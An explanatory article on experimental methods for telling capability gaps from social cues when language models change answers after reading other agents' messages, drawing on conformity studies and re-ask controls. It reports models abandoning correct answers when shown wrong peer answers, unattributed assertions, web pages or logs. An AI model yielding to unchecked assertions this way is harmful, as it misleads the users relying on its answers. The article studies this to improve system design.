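# Separating capability gaps from social cues in experiments with interacting language models

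## What can make one model change its answer after hearing another?

A large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it is given. Developers now often run several models together and pass answers between them, so that the models debate a problem in rounds, vote on it or check one another's work. Each model in such an exchange is called an agent. Researchers can usually show that one agent's answer changed after it saw another's, but it is harder to show why, because a message from another agent tends to introduce several possible causes at once.

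Suppose a small model answers B to a multiple-choice question with options A to D. The experimenter then tells it that "the expert model", which is in fact larger and more accurate, chose C, and includes two sentences of the larger model's reasoning. The experimenter asks again, and the small model answers C.

Suppose a small model answers B, then switches to C after being told that "the expert model", a larger model, chose C. The small model is the receiver and the larger one is its peer. The switch is a harmful revision if B was right and a beneficial revision if C was right. The capability gap is the difference between the two models' accuracy when each works alone. The words "the expert model" are a social cue, meaning information about who is speaking or how many agree.

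At least six things could make a weaker model change its answer after hearing a stronger model's, the most obvious being deference to the stronger model. These explanations predict different results when the experimenter changes the set-up.

1. The receiver would have switched anyway. Then it should switch about as often when the experimenter repeats the question and shows it nothing new (a re-ask control), and its new answers should land on A and D as well as on C.
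2. The reasoning was good. Then the switch should survive if the experimenter deletes the words "the expert model", and should mostly vanish if the experimenter deletes the reasoning or substitutes bad reasoning for the same letter. The larger model's ability has to act through its message, since the message is all the receiver gets.
3. Any asserted answer would have done it. Then a bare "The answer is C", with no speaker and no reasons, should move the receiver nearly as far, and should do so even when C is wrong.
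4. The label did it. Then the same words should move the receiver more under the name "the expert model" than under "another small model", whoever really wrote them.
5. The prompt hinted at the expected response. Inviting a model to reconsider just after an expert has spoken is already a suggestion. Then a new wording of the request should change how often the receiver switches, with message and label as before.
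6. Both models already leaned towards C. Models learn from overlapping text and can pick up the same mistakes. Then the two should often choose C together when neither sees the other, and the switches should cluster on questions where C was already the receiver's close second choice.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and a system builder needs to know which ones matter because the remedies differ. If the receiver changed its answer because of good reasoning, a better peer will lead to better answers, and there may be nothing to repair. If it changed because of the label, the builder can hide the label. That won't help if the receiver follows any asserted answer, so the builder then has to keep unchecked answers out of its prompt or record its own answer before it sees any. If the receiver is unstable, the builder needs to run the question several times independently, and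 if the instruction is leading, the builder needs to rewrite it. When the two models share a leaning, their agreement looks like confirmation. Independent evidence helps in that case, such as a calculation, a source document or a model that fails on different questions.

### How a peer's words reach the receiver

A model in a multi-agent experiment encounters its peers only as a few lines in its prompt, the block of text it processes before writing anything.

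*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tests twelve open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that roughly measure its size. Each model first answers questions alone, and only those it gets right are used in the next step. There, the model sees the question again in a new session, with no record of its earlier answer, along with a list of "previous participants' responses". In the sample prompt, which the paper prints in full, a student proposes that a plant gains mass in proportion to its daily light, and the model must say what kind of statement that is. The list below the answer options has seven lines, each with a participant number, a label such as "AI assistant" and a single letter for the answer. Six lines give the wrong answer, "as a theory", and one, labelled "human participant",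 gives the correct answer, "as a hypothesis". The prompt ends by telling the model that it is its turn.

Soffer and colleagues invented the seven participants and fixed their answers in advance, which makes them scripted peers. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) used a similar method with models up to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024. Its six scripted peers have names, such as Mary, John and George, and give their choices in stock phrases before the tested model answers. The comparison prompt leaves out both the peers' lines and a sentence announcing that six other players are taking part, so a difference in the model's answers between the two prompts could in principle come from the announcement alone.

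A live peer is a model that writes its message during the trial. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), each agent first answers alone. The software then pastes every peer's answer, stated confidence and reasoning into the next prompt, along with the receiver's own previous answer and a warning that the others may be wrong. Live peers supply real reasoning but give the experimenter less control, because a more accurate model's message may differ from a weaker one's in correctness, length, fluency and stated confidence all at once. Soffer and colleagues acknowledge that how far findings with scripted peers carry over to live ones is still an open question.

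The instructions around the peers' words can change too. The debate prompt in *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) tells the model to rework the key steps before reading its peers, and to consider an objection only if it identifies a specific error. When there are no peer responses to show, a different instruction takes over: find the least certain step and derive it again. Anyone who compared answers under the two prompts would be comparing two instructions as well as the presence of peers. (The model can't obey the first instruction literally, either. It processes the whole prompt, peers included, before it writes its first word.)

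### Asch's lines, and two reasons for yielding

Much of this research descends from a 1950s experiment described in Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Asch asked groups of seven to nine college students, one student at a time, which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one student in each group were working for him, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People who match such lines alone err less than 1 per cent of the time, but the 123 real subjects sided with the wrong majority in 36.8 per cent of their selections. That figure is a share of answers, although Weng and colleagues give it as the share of people who conformed at least once. The share who did so was about three quarters, since about a quarter of the subjects never yielded.

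Asch's line-matching experiments already had the main parts of the model experiments, with accomplices as scripted peers and people matching lines alone as the control. They also had the same difficulty in establishing why subjects gave wrong answers. In interviews afterwards, some of the subjects who had yielded most said they had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right", while others had gone along so as "not to spoil your results". Their wrong answers looked the same on the score sheet. Asch had similar doubts about older studies, in which psychologists raised or lowered people's opinion of a literary passage by attributing it to a different author. He suggested that those subjects were perhaps only giving the answers they thought good subjects should give.

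Also in 1955, Deutsch and Gerard named the two kinds of reason in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence leads a person to accept what another says "as evidence about reality". Normative influence leads a person to conform to what others expect, for instance to win approval or avoid ridicule. Deutsch and Gerard observed that the two commonly occur together, and they tried to vary one without the other. Some of their 101 students sat facing three accomplices, much as in the original. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while a hidden helper worked the lights that supposedly showed the other subjects' choices. Another set also sat behind partitions, but were promised theatre tickets if their group was among those that made the fewest errors.

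Over two series of 18 judgments, with no written commitment beforehand, subjects averaged 7.08 errors in the majority's direction face to face, 5.92 behind partitions and 12.47 when tickets were offered as a prize. Errors doubled even though the prize was for accuracy. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the rise to normative influence, because the tickets had made strangers into a group. Seven of the fifteen subjects in that condition mentioned feeling obliged to the others. The errors behind partitions point to informational influence. Those subjects had much less reason to please anyone but still made far more errors than people judging alone, so they were presumably treating the lights that showed the others' answers as evidence. The partitions did not fully separate the two influences, because many subjects did not realise that the others couldn't identify them.

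Deutsch and Gerard added that a person might also revise a judgment after consulting a measuring or computing machine, and that this influence could hardly be called normative. When one language model influences another, both are machines, and it is unclear what a model would gain from a group's approval. Researchers can still vary whether a prompt contains sentences that would put a person under normative or informational influence. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models, the newest of them GPT-5.1, vote on whether a room should display an apple or a banana. The prompt gives the model a private preference for one fruit and tells it that others favour the other. It then adds either that everyone will see the vote, to create social pressure, or that the others have visited the room and checked its wall colour and lighting,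 to give them an informational advantage.

Telling a model that its ballot is public is a neat way to pose the question, but it might also hint at which vote the experimenter expects. Interviews helped Asch understand why people conformed, but they are little help with models. According to *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), a model's explanation of why it conformed probably reflects phrasing from its training text rather than a true motive.

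### Pulling the causes apart

In the opening case, the peer was larger, was labeled an expert, gave reasons and asserted an answer, and the receiver got a second try at the question. These factors are confounds because they varied together, so the result can't be attributed to any one of them. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) identifies a confound found throughout conformity research. The usual prompt both names a speaker and repeats an answer, and a model could be changing its answer in response to either.

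An ablation removes one ingredient and holds the rest fixed. If the experimenter deletes the label "the expert model" but keeps the answer, any switching that remains does not require the label. Hu and Qu did this with six small open-weight models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters). They asked each model the same question twice and, in between, inserted six lines asserting one answer. The lines appeared to come from nobody (the no-source condition), numbered persons, named people chatting, or a panel of expert professors. An ablation can easily change more than intended. Asking again without the inserted lines also shortens the prompt, so they ran another comparison with six neutral reminders in the same place. Their expert version adds both a tag on each line and an introduction about professors, so they treat it as a test of the whole framing. In the main test, the lines asserted the wrong answer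 the receiver already rated most probable, so a prior leaning could explain some of the switching. They therefore repeated the test with a wrong option picked at random.

An experiment can't remove every nuisance feature, because the expert has to answer with some letter and the options have to come in some order. If the expert always says C, and the receiver has a habit of picking C, the habit will look like deference. Counterbalancing varies these features across trials so that none always goes with the same condition. The habit or order effect remains in individual trials, but it no longer favours one condition. Bito and colleagues ran each vote in both directions, apple against banana and banana against apple, and averaged the two. Soffer and colleagues, who told some receivers that they belonged to a Blue group among Blue and Green participants, repeated the test with the colours swapped.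 Deutsch and Gerard had about half their subjects judge the lines first in view, and the rest first from memory.

Separating the larger model's message from its title takes a crossed design, which tests every combination of two or more factors. Here the factors are the model that really wrote the message and the model the experimenter announces. Suppose the receiver switched at these rates (the numbers are invented):

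| Who wrote the message | Announced as "the expert model" | Announced as "a small model" |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 60% | 40% |
| Small model | 50% | 30% |

An experimenter who used only truthful labels would see 60 against 30 and report a gap of 30 points. The full table shows that the title adds 20 of those points, whoever wrote the message, and the large model's message adds 10 under either title. Real results may not add up so neatly. If the top-left cell were 60 and the other three were 30, neither the title nor the message would have an effect alone. Only the combination would, which statisticians call an interaction. Truthful labels would give the same 60 against 30 in both cases. Soffer and colleagues instead cross whether the mistaken majority belongs to the receiver's group with whether the one peer with the right answer does.

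Crossing six causes with two settings each produces 64 combinations, so an experimenter will normally cross two or three and hold the others fixed. That choice limits what the result can show. The invented table, for instance, has no condition in which the receiver gets only the question again, so some or all of the 30 per cent in its bottom-right cell might have switched without hearing from a peer.

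## How often would the model have changed its answer with no peer present?

A language model will often change its answer just because it is asked the question again, so attributing every change to the peer overstates the peer's influence. The re-ask control and the no-source condition help to show by how much. Conformity experiments commonly lack one or both, and two papers from 2026 show how much difference these controls make.

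### Asking again without peers

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five agents, all copies of the 2024 model GPT-4o, on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. The agents disagreed on 1,048 questions. Eight of those had missing records, which left 1,040 questions, or 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again under three separate prompts. The first showed the agent its earlier answer and asked it to reconsider. The second added the four peers' answers, and the third also added their reasoning.

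With no peers in the prompt, 36.98 per cent of the answers changed. This rose to 46.85 per cent when the prompt included the peers' answers, and to 50.56 per cent when it also included their reasoning. The last figure alone would overstate the effect of debate, because more than a third of the answers changed without any.

The 37 per cent is high partly because Hao and colleagues tested only questions on which GPT-4o's answers already varied. All five agents were the same model with the same prompt, running at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. Hosted models still vary at that setting, and the test included a question only if five identical calls had produced different answers. A request to reconsider changed 16.7 per cent of answers on all 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 39.24 per cent on the subset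 where the copies disagreed.

Hao and colleagues also wanted to know which individual changes to attribute to the peers. They set aside the 1,923 pairs whose answer changed on re-asking and called the other 3,277 stable. When the prompt listed the peers' answers, 960 of the stable pairs switched to one of those answers. They call this share, 29.3 per cent, the strict-conformity rate.

One re-ask is not enough to show that a receiver's answer is stable. Suppose 100 receivers each say A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time, whatever their peers say, and all of them happen to say A at first. On the re-ask, about 70 say A again and count as stable. The experimenter then shows those 70 a peer who says B, and about 21 of them say B. The strict-conformity rate is then 30 per cent, even though the peer had no influence. More re-asks would not fix this in the example, because the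 receivers that kept saying A would still have a 30 per cent chance of saying B the next time. It would help to ask the stable receivers once more without a peer and subtract the rate at which they say B from the strict-conformity rate.

The published counts give some idea of how much this matters for GPT-4o. The calculation below, which Hao and colleagues did not make, sorts their 5,200 pairs by what happened on the re-ask and what happened when the peers' answers were shown.

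| | Kept its answer with peers' answers shown | Changed its answer with peers' answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its answer on the re-ask | 2,183 | 1,094 |
| Changed its answer on the re-ask | 581 | 1,342 |

If the peers' answers had no effect, the two prompts would be repeats of the same trial, and 1,094 and 581 should be about equal. The difference of 513 pairs, about 10 per cent of the total, is the net increase in changes with the peers' answers present. Nearly twice as many pairs, 960 or 18 per cent of the total, were labelled as strict conformity.

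The true number of conforming pairs may not be 513. Some of the 581 may have kept their answer because a peer agreed with it, so peers may have affected more pairs than the net figure suggests. A receiver that was going to change anyway may also have picked a different new answer because of what its peers said. The net figure is closer to a minimum for the peers' effect, while the 29.3 per cent includes an unknown share of changes that happened by chance. A single re-ask may miss some conformity when answers are random, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge, but it can also make random changes look like conformity.

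One way around the problem is to look at which options the changed answers move to. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. They used each model's first answer as the baseline and did not ask again without peers. All the peers endorsed the same wrong option, which a fixed rule chose without regard to the model's leanings. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with four options, 83.6 per cent of the right answers that models abandoned moved to that option. Random changes would have spread over all three wrong options. By a rough calculation from their figures, fewer than 5 in every 100 right answers moved to the other two wrong options, so chance should have moved only about 2 to the peers' option, compared with the 23 that Hussain and Nielbo found.

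The same argument is much weaker for the GPT-4o debates, because the peers were copies of the receiver and gave answers it was likely to switch to by itself. It would help to ask the receiver the question again without showing it the peers' answers, and count how often it switches to one of them.

The timing of a change can also help distinguish peer influence from ordinary drift. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran three small open-weight models through debates and through a matching number of re-asks with no peer present. Wherever an answer had changed, they went back and forced the model to answer before it had written any reasoning. On Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer already matched the eventual one in 65.4 per cent of changes after reading peers, against 22.3 per cent of changes on re-asking. The gap was narrower on Llama-3.1-8B, at 52.4 against 35.4 per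 cent. Many of the changes in a debate therefore look different from drift, because the model had its new answer once it had read its peers, before it wrote any reasoning.

### The re-ask rate is not a constant

The re-ask rate varies far too much between models to measure once and subtract everywhere. Hao and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Pro test on two newer models, again using the questions on which each model's copies disagreed. When re-asked, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9 per cent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1 per cent.

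Qwen3-Plus also shows how badly the strict definition can mislead. It changed only 47.8 per cent of its answers when it saw its peers' answers, far fewer than when no peer was present. Hao and colleagues suggest that the peers' answers may have narrowed the model's choices. Yet 169 of its roughly 437 stable pairs meet the strict definition of conformity, a rate of about 39 per cent, which is higher than GPT-4o's.

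The wording of the request also affects how often answers change. Of the same initial GPT-4o answers, 8.8 per cent changed after "Please answer this question again" and 16.7 per cent after "Please reconsider this question". An experimenter who used the first wording in the control and the second in the peer condition could therefore report about 8 percentage points of conformity that came from the wording. Hao and colleagues avoided this problem by using "reconsider" in all three of their main prompts.

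A re-ask also differs from an exact repeat because in a re-ask the model usually sees its earlier answer and a request to think again. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, sent models the same prompt twice. GPT-4o changed 4 of 50 answers. Thirteen model versions, tested with the temperature unset, together changed one of 645 answers. Satla and Nagaraj note that a single repeat can't identify the cause of any individual switch, which is the weakness in the strict-conformity rate.

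The solution is to ask each question many times. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) did this with six much stronger models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each question was a sentence with a blank and four words to choose from. The models answered it 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that other participants had all chosen a particular word. Every trial was a fresh conversation, so the comparison is between two sets of answers and doesn't require explaining why any single answer changed.

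When the others favoured a word that the model sometimes wrote unprompted, its share rose by 22 points with one other participant and by 49 points with ten. At ten participants the rise ran from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the word was far in meaning from the model's own choice, the share didn't move at all. (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou always had the group back the word that the model had chosen less often alone, which could inflate the rise for evenly matched words, but only by about 4 points.)

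Frontier models therefore do shift by much more than chance when told what others chose. But both words fit the sentences, so there is no right answer and going along with others is hardly a failure. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also had no condition in which the word appeared without the participants, so we can't tell whether the models were influenced by the group's choice or just by seeing the word.

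### Taking away the speaker

Hu and Qu built their experiment to make that separation. One reason was a gap in their earlier paper with Lucheng Fu, *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026). In that paper, harmful revision rose from 15.6 per cent when the peers were split to 62.9 per cent when all of them were wrong. Every condition had speakers in it, so the results don't show what the same wrong answer would do by itself, or how much of the rise was due to the group's unanimity.

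In the newer experiment, Hu and Qu tested small models from 2024 (three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2) on seven sets of science, knowledge and reasoning questions. They counted the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. The same prompt then always produces the same answer, so no changes are due to chance. Changes in the re-ask control come from the request to double-check, and changes in the other conditions come from whatever Hu and Qu put in the prompt.

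| What the model read before answering again | Harmful revision |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six lines asserting an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines asserting the right answer, no speaker | 25.7% |
| Six lines asserting a wrong answer, from numbered persons | 57.4% |
| Six lines asserting a wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
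| Six lines asserting a wrong answer, from named people chatting | 66.8% |
| Six lines asserting a wrong answer, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

When the models were shown a wrong answer with no source, they abandoned two thirds of their right answers on average. Attributing the wrong answer to a panel of professors raised that rate by 12.9 points, while attributing it to numbered persons lowered it by 9. All six models gave up many right answers even with no source, from 42.0 per cent for Gemma-2-9B to 91.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. For Gemma and Llama, unlike the average, attribution to numbered persons raised the rate, by between 6 and 10 points.

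Hu and Qu compare the 66.5 per cent with the 10.3 per cent from the plain re-ask. A closer comparison in their results is the condition in which the six unattributed lines contained the right answer, since only the letter differs. Oddly, a quarter of the right answers still turned wrong when the lines matched them. This suggests that part of the 66.5 per cent comes from the lines appearing at all, and that about 41 points depend on which answer they contain. That effect is still large, and it can also correct errors. Among answers that were wrong to begin with, six unattributed lines with the right answer corrected 63.1 per cent, against 7.6 per cent for the plain re-ask.

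Several controls test simpler explanations. If the models were copying any letter they were shown, "The answer is E" should have worked on a question with options A to D, but it produced only 15.2 per cent harmful revision, less than the neutral reminders. If the effect depended on exact repetition, wording each of the six lines differently should have weakened it, but the rate stayed at 65.9 per cent. A randomly chosen wrong option produced nearly as much harmful revision as the one the model found most plausible.

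Hu and Qu also hid the options and had two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answer in their own words. Harmful revision reached 75.4 per cent when the models saw an unattributed answer, but a plain re-ask already produced about 49 per cent in this format. The unattributed answer therefore added 26.5 points, which makes this result weaker than the main one despite the high rate.

The "random string" control varied how the prompt described the inserted text. For the same two models, the harmful revision rate was 97.0 per cent with six bare lines, 91.5 per cent when the lines were attributed to a person, and 98.9 per cent when they were attributed to a retrieved reference. Calling them an unrelated random string lowered the rate to 52.0 per cent. The models were somewhat sensitive to the text's supposed credibility, but they still gave up about half their right answers when the prompt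 called the text random, compared with only 7.5 per cent after a plain re-ask on the same two datasets.

### One line or several speakers

Hu and Qu then tested whether the models were responding to the number of speakers. Again using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they compared repeats of a single bare line with the same number of differently named speakers. One bare line overturned 91.6 per cent of right answers, and one named speaker overturned 51.3 per cent. Six repeats of the bare line overturned 74.7 per cent, and six named speakers overturned 62.7 per cent.

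An answer repeated in the prompt with no peer present can therefore move these models more than a group of peers does. In a system of several agents, an answer pasted into the prompt repeatedly, perhaps because the agents all read the same web page, can influence the models as much as a real majority. Hu and Qu tentatively hypothesize that models treat repeated assertions as independent evidence. Their results fit this poorly, because six copies of the line moved the models less than one copy did. They suggest that many identical lines start to look like tampering.

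These percentages also vary between tests. Two versions of the same condition, six bare lines, produced 97.0 per cent in the random-string test and 74.7 per cent here, with the same two models and the same two datasets. This 22-point gap supports Hu and Qu's warning not to compare levels across their tests.

### Is a speaker hiding in the bare assertion?

One objection is that "The answer is C" implies that somebody thinks so, even with no peer present, because nearly every assertion in the human writing that models are trained on was made by someone.

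Hu and Qu reply that they call the condition "speaker-free" only in the sense that it removes every named person, group, status and majority, and that a model may still treat the text as evidence. They also placed the wrong answer in text that does not resemble a conversation. The rate of harmful revision was 74.8 per cent with an unknown web page and 67.7 per cent with a corrupted log, at least as high as with the bare lines. If the bare lines had worked only because the model imagined a group of people, putting them in a log file should have reduced their effect.

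This is a decent argument against the idea that the models imagined a crowd, but a less convincing one against the idea that they imagined a questioner. The inserted lines arrive with the request to answer again, so a model could take them, even a log file containing an answer, as a hint from whoever is asking. When the models explained their no-source changes, they mentioned people or a consensus in only 2.9 per cent of cases. But 95 per cent of the explanations were arguments about the question itself, so the lack of references to a speaker is little evidence that the models weren't responding to one. The experiment does show that these models can abandon a right answer without a named speaker or visible majority, but it doesn't show whether they were deferring to the user.

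Hu and Qu's models also had to reply immediately with a letter and a confidence score, without reasoning first. This may make any inserted answer seem more influential than it would be in ordinary use.

### The same controls on newer models

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating both controls in a realistic setting. In its pipeline, one model drafts an answer and passes it to a second model, which can check it against its own source material. The second model is either GPT-4o mini or one of four newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6.

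The re-ask control gave the receiving model the same number of calls but no peer's draft to read. On a set of database queries, GPT-4o mini went from right to wrong 17 times with the draft and twice without it. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the counts were 9 and 0. The models' tendency to change answers when simply asked again therefore explains very little of the harm on these queries.

Gong and colleagues then presented the draft as a teammate's message, as the output of an unverified tool, or with no attribution. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, these labels made no detectable difference to how often the models changed their answers. For GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, they showed that the rates were within 5 points of each other, but Kimi K2.6 changed too few answers for a firm conclusion. This supports Hu and Qu's main finding, since the words "from a teammate" seem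 to have had little effect.

In Gong and colleagues' experiment, drafts overturned 11.1 per cent of the answers that the receiver could get right alone, across all receivers and tasks, and 32 per cent in the worst combination. Hu and Qu's figure of 66.5 per cent is far higher, but the experiments differ in many other ways. Gong and colleagues' receivers had evidence to hand and read one draft instead of six repeated lines, and many of the drafts were correct.

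One result suggests that speaker labels may matter more when models grade answers than when they answer questions. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), repeating a candidate answer six times without names had little effect on the ratings. Attributing the same content to named people lowered them by 0.07 to 0.15 points, which was the largest part of the difference. The attribution added both names and the impression of several speakers, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

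The no-source condition has not yet been run on the models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested. Hu and Qu name hosted frontier systems as a next step, but nobody appears to have published that experiment.

### What do the peer's reasons add?

Hao and colleagues tested whether a peer's reasoning adds anything when its bare answer already has such a large effect. They had one peer present a fixed wrong answer in four ways. They picked the 500 test cases because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them, so the rates can't be generalized to ordinary debates.

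| How the peer presented the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With generic text that doesn't address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With a plausible but wrong argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Every model adopted the wrong answer more often after a specific argument than after empty text. Compared with a bare claim of correctness, empty text raised GPT-4o's rate of adopting the wrong answer by 13 points but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 12. The specific arguments were also longer, so some of their advantage may come from length.

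Hao and colleagues told the receiver in every case that its earlier answer had been the correct one, but GPT-4o had actually answered correctly in only 253 of the 500 cases. In 193 of the others, its real first answer was the same wrong answer that the peer was now proposing, so GPT-4o may have been returning to its own mistake rather than being persuaded. The differences between the four rows are more reliable than the values in each row, because all four use the same cases.

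### Does the debate help the group?

Even if peers change a model's answers, a system builder will mostly care whether the final decision improves. In the main GPT-4o experiment, a majority vote over the agents' first answers got 76.22 per cent of the 4,900 questions right. The vote scored 77.35 per cent after the agents reconsidered without seeing each other, and 77.35 per cent again after full debate, in which they read each other's answers and reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, full debate turned 107 majority decisions from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong, and it used 57 per cent more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

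Individual agents did gain a little from their peers. On the questions where they had disagreed, their accuracy rose from 36.88 per cent to 42.17 per cent after re-asking and 45.87 per cent after full debate, so more than half of the improvement came from re-asking alone. The gain from peers was small partly because many agents had no peer with the right answer. This was true of 891 of the 1,811 pairs that started wrong and kept the same answer when re-asked, and only 205 of the 1,811 had a majority of peers who were right.

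Telling agents to resist their peers didn't help either. Hao and colleagues told the agents most likely to switch to change their answers only for a concrete reason. This reduced both harmful and beneficial adoptions of peers' answers, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off in their 23 models. On MMLU, the best published prompt they tried reduced the loss of right answers to wrong peers by 7.9 points, but it also reduced corrections from right peers by 15.3 points.

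Smaller models can do worse in a debate than by themselves. *The Cost of Consensus* compares three rounds of debate among ten copies of a model with three rounds in which each copy revises its work in isolation. On hard arithmetic problems, Ministral-3-8B scored 48.3 per cent in isolation and 20.7 per cent in debate, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.0 and 58.8 per cent. Debate scored lower than isolated revision in all six combinations of model and benchmark, although for Llama 3.1 8B the gap was small enough to be chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

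In another control, agents read their peers' reasoning about different problems. Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.2 per cent on the arithmetic with this irrelevant material, higher than when it read reasoning about the same problem. A single answer from the model was right 25.6 per cent of the time, so a study that compared debate only with a single attempt would have reported that debate more than doubled accuracy.

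Batra and colleagues report results slightly more favorable to debate, which beat a vote over the agents' first answers by about one point in two of their three models. But debate also increased the share of groups that agreed unanimously on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with re-asking.

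## Are weaker models more easily swayed, or only less sure of the answer?

Many of the highest rates of harmful revision come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. This could reflect deference, but a weak model also starts with fewer right answers and is less sure of the ones it has. A person might likewise change more answers in a physics exam than in a spelling test without being more deferential. Raw rates of change reflect both deference and capability, and the ranking of two models can depend on which answers the experimenter counts.

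### Three ways to count the same changes

Suppose a small and a large model each answer 100 questions alone, and a peer then proposes a wrong answer to every question.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when alone | 40 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Confident right answers lost | 1 of 10 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Unsure right answers lost | 15 of 30 (50%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Lost, out of all right answers | 16 of 40 (40%) | 22 of 90 (24%) |
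| Lost, out of all questions | 16 of 100 (16%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

The large model looks easier to sway when swayed answers are counted as a share of all questions, mostly because it had more right answers to lose. The small model looks much easier to sway when only initially right answers are counted. At equal confidence, the large model is easier to sway in both rows. The small model's 40 per cent is high only because it was unsure of three quarters of its right answers, compared with a ninth for the large model. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

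The rows that match on confidence show whether ability changes how a model responds to peers. A builder who wants to know how many answers a bad peer will make wrong can use the bottom row instead.

How often a model changes its answer is a poor measure of how often debate leads it into error. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) ran debates among three copies of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, about 71 and 73 per cent respectively. But debate turned 8.46 per cent of correct majorities into wrong ones for Llama, compared with only 2.15 per cent for Sonnet.

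### Less sure or more deferential?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a way to define the difference. Suppose a question has two options, and the receiver favours A while its peer says B. If the peer's errors are unrelated to the receiver's, then:

odds of A afterwards = odds of A before ÷ (odds that the peer is right)^w

The exponent w is the weight that the receiver gives its peer's answer. Bayes' rule sets w at 1, and a receiver with a higher w is too deferential. When a peer that is right 80 per cent of the time answers B, a receiver with a w of 1 divides its odds on A by 4. A receiver that is 60 per cent sure of A goes from odds of 1.5 to 0.375 and switches to B. One that is 90 per cent sure goes from 9 to 2.25 and stays with A. Both give the peer the same weight, so neither is more deferential, and the less sure one was right to switch.

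To estimate w, an experimenter has to vary how sure the same model is. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* does this with the information-cascade experiment from behavioural economics, in which each participant has a private clue and sees what others chose. Making the clues more or less reliable changes the uncertainty without swapping in a weaker model. A modified Bayesian model then separates informational from normative influence, and the balance between them shifts with the reliability of the clues. The study's hypothesis, borrowed from psychology, is that decision-makers shift from analysing evidence to relying on others when they are uncertain. If that holds for language models, w itself rises when a model is unsure. A weak model would then defer more because it is less sure, and both explanations in the heading would be partly right.

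Evidence conflicts on how well a model's initial confidence predicts conformity. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models were initially more confident on questions where they never gave in, however many peers opposed them, than on questions where they gave in at least once. It describes initial confidence as a key predictor of conformity. Hu and Qu found it a poor predictor in their six small models. When a right answer that a model abandoned was compared with one it kept, the abandoned answer had the lower initial confidence only about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Even among right answers to which a model gave over 99 per cent probability, between 52 and 70 per cent turned wrong in the no-source condition.

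Both findings can hold if low confidence raises the risk of being swayed on average but is a weak predictor for any one answer. Confidence is also hard to compare between models, because 90 per cent from a small model may not mean the same as 90 per cent from a large one. Matching questions on how often each model gets them right over repeated attempts would be safer.

### Right answers that were lucky guesses

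The usual fix is to count only the questions a model answered correctly before seeing its peers' answers. This stops the experimenter from blaming peers for errors the model had already made, but it doesn't ensure that weaker and stronger models are equally sure of the remaining answers.

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses evenly among k options on the rest. Its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/k. A model that scores 40 per cent on a four-option test then knows only 20 per cent of the answers, so half of its right answers are guesses. For a model that scores 90 per cent, guesses make up about 4 per cent of the right answers. The filter therefore leaves the weak model with many answers that any disturbance could change, and the strong model with hardly any. Adding options reduces the problem. If a model scores 40 per cent on a ten-option test, guesses make up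 only a sixth of its right answers.

Selection also affects comparisons of how often models revise wrong answers. A strong model gets few questions wrong, and those are likely to be the hardest ones, so a low rate of beneficial revision may reflect the difficulty of the questions more than the model's resistance to correction.

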